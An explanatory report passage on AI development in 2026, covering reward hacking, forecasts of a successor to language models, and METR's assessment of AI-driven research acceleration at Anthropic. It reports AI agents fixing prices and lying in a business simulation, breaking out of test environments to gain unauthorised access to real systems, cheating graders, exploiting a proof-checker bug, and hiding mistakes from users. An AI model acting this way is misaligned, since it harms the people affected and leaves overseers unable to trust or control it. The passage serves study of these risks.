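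The theory fits the Opus experiment less well, because the model's character seemed to change only when it was being graded. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* that the model may treat cheating a grader as part of the exercise, and so have no reason to act like a villain elsewhere. He considers this potentially very good news, because the harm from RLVR would then be limited to tasks that resemble RLVR.

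Real work can resemble a graded task, however, since a business has profits and a sales team has targets. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise a business's profits, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. They aren't sure whether such behaviour always comes from the assistant character. They expect that much more reward training could create goals that belong to no character, as it did in AlphaZero, which never learned from people. It seems to them that the theory predicted behaviour at least as well in 2025 as before, although companies greatly expanded reward training that year.

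### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents acted outside their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's new rules require staff to stop a training run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The company also asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently (OpenAI, 2026).

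Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and added monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It later found a fourth incident of its own, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and notified everyone affected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that flawed training tasks were partly to blame. The company had already found warning signs. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through this review, sometimes because staff had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

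Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause. The simulations in the Opus experiment drew on the real incidents, so the experiment shows that cheating could have contributed, but not how much. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking results from training capable models on imperfect substitutes for what people want, whatever the details of the training. If so, better tasks should reduce the problem but are unlikely to remove it.

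### Whether newer models behave better

Newer models also do better on some tests of honesty, even though they have had more reward training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported on a test by the AI security company Gray Swan, which measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. More reward training therefore does not necessarily lead to more cheating, at least when a company works hard to prevent it.

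Low rates still add up over many tasks. An agent with 100 independent chances to cheat each day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days at a rate of 0.8%, and on nearly every day at 4.1%. A low score also doesn't rule out a problem that appears only in other settings. Zvi Mowshowitz still found that GPT-6.2 Astra tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would score highly.

*How hard a problem is alignment* is more hopeful about language models. It argues that some older worries about AI do not apply to them, but estimates that only 10–20% of the work needed to make superintelligence safe has been done.

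### Learning without human examples

David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a system without human data. Such a system would lack whatever protection human writing provides. Byrnes thinks it would never have learned any reliable niceness for rewards to erode.

Some methods that developers use on language models would probably also stop working on a system that learned only from its own experience. On Marks and colleagues' theory, inoculation works because the model already associates unauthorised cheating with bad character, and such a system would not have that association. OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading their written reasoning. Forlini notes that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals, but a system that had never learned a human language might not produce any reasoning that people could read.

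Such a system would not copy fictional villains or human resentment, and cheating on a test would not make it take on a villain's character. But it would have no reason to care about people unless its rewards gave it one.

Silver and Sutton expect users to notice a bad reward and correct it before it does much harm. That would have worked for the boat, because anyone watching could see it going in circles. It would work less well for an agent that was rewarded when users were satisfied and so learned to hide its mistakes. Byrnes thinks developers might be able to write a reward that makes an AI value kindness for its own sake, as social instincts do in people. He is trying to work out how, but says the problem is unsolved.

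## Whether the companies would change course, and how fast

If language models cannot reach general intelligence, the companies that build them could adopt whatever works better. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm (a different basic design or way of learning), it may not be a long way off, because a new paradigm could arrive soon and the leading companies could then put enormous computing power behind it.

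### How long a paradigm lasts

To estimate when the next major change in AI methods will come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally revolutionary successor in about nine more. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same rule implies a change as large as deep learning in about 16 years.

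These are middle estimates, and a successor could come much sooner. The rule treats today as a random moment in the paradigm's life. If a successor to the transformer arrives within three years, the transformer's era will have lasted 12 years at most, and today will fall in its last quarter. A random moment falls in the last quarter 25% of the time. In general, if a paradigm has lasted T years so far:

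chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

With T = 16, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance this large should allow a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years. He points out that people who think language models will reach AGI expect it in about the same period. But the formula also gives a 10% chance that the transformer will have no successor for 81 years.

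The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander lists several other landmarks, and the formula gives a very different result for each.

| Landmark taken as the start | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16% |
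| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 43% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 60% |

Some of this spread makes sense, because large advances should be rarer than small ones. But nobody knows how large the missing advance is, if there is one. LeCun's world models would replace language models, yet Meta built V-JEPA 2 out of transformers, so one could reasonably call the change either modest or major.

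Today is not a random moment either, since people are asking about a successor because language models have become so successful. That success could mean the paradigm is in the middle of its life rather than near the end. The rule also ignores everything about the field except its age. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI will add to it.

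Genewein and colleagues describe the opposite pressure, that discoveries get harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Alexander replies that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the added difficulty. His reply is less reassuring here because most of the new people and money in AI have gone into language models rather than the search for their successor.

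The formula also doesn't predict what the next paradigm will be able to do. That paradigm could be as important as the transformer and still fall short of general intelligence.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas" at roughly 50%. If it needs at most one, and Alexander's 25% is right, the chance that nothing essential will be missing in three years is 50% plus half of 25%, or about 63%. The chance is lower if AGI needs two. Both inputs are rough, since one is an opinion from a podcast and the other comes from a single date. Still, they show that someone can doubt language models without expecting a long wait. Hassabis now expects AGI in two or three years, so he presumably thinks people will find any missing ideas quickly.

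### Whether a company could switch within months

Alexander's second argument, about incentives, is that the leading companies will not risk pursuing alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stopped, he says, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had until one worked, and progress would resume from where it had stopped. On this view, anyone who extends the present trend could be right about the pace of AI even if something other than language models continues it. Genewein and colleagues also expect true paradigm shifts to come mostly after improvements to the current method reach a ceiling.

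The companies already take small risks on alternatives, including Google DeepMind's world models and OpenAI's research on new architectures. Alexander's claim is more accurate for their largest training runs. The side projects support his argument, because a company that has experimented with a method for years could expand it faster than one starting from nothing.

A company can reassign its chips quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That work probably needed little preparation, though, because OpenAI was already developing those models.

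Reinforcement learning on language models also grew fast after 2024, but the companies added this stage to models they already had.

Google's experience with the transformer is a less encouraging precedent. Google invented the design and had plenty of chips, but OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, and Google's two AI laboratories had to scramble to catch up, as Transformer describes. Alexander says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which would take much less time now that the data centres exist. That is a good answer about chips, but having chips does not help a company recognise which of its many research projects should get them, and this seems to have been part of Google's difficulty.

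Another reply to Alexander is that some methods would require companies to build a new system rather than add to an existing one. They can give a language model a better memory or a new stage of training. But David Silver's planned system would learn without human data, and Byrnes's brain-like AI would start from random settings. A company that switched to either could keep its chips, buildings and many of its engineers, but its trained models and trillions of words of text would lose much of their value.

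Genewein and colleagues list several weaknesses of language models that might require a change this drastic. One arises when a model learns to act from records of what people did. In hospital records, a prescription for heart pills is good evidence of heart disease, because a doctor examined the patient first. A model that writes such a prescription may also treat it as evidence of heart disease, even though no doctor has examined the patient. If the only fix is for the system to learn from its own actions, a large store of human records is a poor starting point. Genewein and colleagues add that all the weaknesses they list have eased somewhat in newer models, and that the current method may lead to AGI through gradual changes.

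Some paradigms might run on different hardware, such as chips that imitate neurons. A company that switched to one of these would also have to replace the equipment in its data centres, which would probably take years.

So "a few months" is plausible for a method that builds on language models but optimistic for one that starts from scratch. Progress also might not resume from the same level. The head of a leading world-model company compares today's world models to GPT-2, which is far less capable than current language models. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to look useless at first and then overtake language models within two years. The present trend would not be a good guide in either case.

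### Whether AI could find the successor

Even if a language model could not become generally intelligent, it might invent something that could. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that scaling does not have to solve continual learning automatically, since a scaled-up model might invent a solution "because it's a researcher." He does not expect this soon, because he thinks going outside their own paradigm will be too hard for language models.

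Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI could keep improving after AGI, and companies could pursue versions of all four now. The first is more computing power and data, and the second is a new paradigm. The third is many agents working together to achieve more than any one of them could alone, as people do in a large organisation. The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress on one route can help the others. For instance, a company could use more computing power to run agents that look for a new paradigm.

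They describe three forms of recursive improvement, which they compare to human evolution. The genetic form changes the AI's own design, such as its code, learning method or chips. In the cultural form, AI produces proofs, tools and other data that later systems learn from. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed the same. In the cooperative form, agents specialise, which saves resources that can support more agents. Most groups of agents today gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

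Only the genetic form directly produces a new kind of AI. One early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, the computer scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. However, a new theory of learning is harder to score than a faster algorithm.

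If AI researchers became as good as human ones, companies could increase their number very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts improvements in chips, spending and algorithms together, grows about tenfold a year:

1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

At a growth rate of tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Sustaining Moore's law took the same increase in researchers over half a century. If the company's spending stayed flat, growth would be about 4.5-fold a year, and an 18-fold increase would take nearly two years. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

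They might also lack the right ideas. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, suspects that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. According to the paper, a modern model whose training data stopped before Newton would be highly unlikely to work its way to general relativity. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a modern model. Finding a successor to the language model would also be easier than that, because AI researchers already have world models, reinforcement learning and a large neuroscience literature to build on.

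A lack of reliable feedback could be a more immediate obstacle. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Many others copied this, though some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Agents in charge of a research programme could also produce results that looked impressive but were worthless. The risk seems greatest for a new paradigm, since existing tests measure what existing models do.

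### What OpenAI's research agents do

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

The figure of 3.1 measures running time, not output. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed fix adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. "Researcher" here includes project managers and people who maintain research software.

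OpenAI has other signs that the agents are useful. Each person who runs experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, though the supply of chips had also grown. Attendance fell at several of the sessions where staff get help with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

The agents still often need help with longer tasks. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. Output grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share.

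That does not prove agents are bad at planning, since a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, and managers may prefer to make those decisions themselves. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The data therefore show agents speeding up research that people direct, and contain no example of an agent proposing a new kind of AI.

### METR's study of Anthropic

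OpenAI measured its own agents, while an outside group, METR, assessed Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

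METR's main measure was Anthropic's own capability index. METR compared how fast scores on the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
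| METR's analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the later speed-up also looks larger than it is if progress was unusually slow in the starting period.

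METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and seldom contributes on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon.

In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two figures are easier to reconcile if staff were thinking mainly of the work they give to AI. Someone who does 55% of a job 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, finishes the job only about twice as fast.

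The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

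Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, concluded from the study's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

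Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

### Faster research and new ideas

METR found that Anthropic is getting better about twice as fast at the well-specified tasks that make up Anthropic's index. That does not show that the company would find a new paradigm twice as fast. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals. In November, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training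 a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This partly fits Byrnes's view. He expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines and code editors, so people would still have to make the discovery that leads to superintelligence. But agents that run experiments for days already do much more than code editors. Claude also contributed a key idea to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although that was in mathematics, where a computer could check the result.

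Even a pure tool could bring the discovery forward. Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas for a new kind of AI, one of which works, and can test 20 a year. Finding the right one would take about five years on average. Agents that quadrupled the rate of testing would cut this to about 15 months. Faster testing would not help if the right idea was not on the list, or if it did so badly in a small first test that the laboratory dropped it. Byrnes expects the second problem, because he thinks early versions of the new AI will do nothing that language models cannot.

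New methods can also speed up progress without any help from AI systems that do research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models, on top of a one-off jump when they appeared. That is at least as large as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Epoch AI cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other changes that companies made around the same time. But people came up with reasoning models, and every leading company was able to add reasoning to its language models.

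Outsiders might not notice a switch to something more radical. McCandlish said that Anthropic withheld "exactly what is driving the speedup" partly because the details would show other developers how to achieve it. A company that found a successor to the language model would have the same reason to keep quiet, and for a while its test scores might look like ordinary fast progress.
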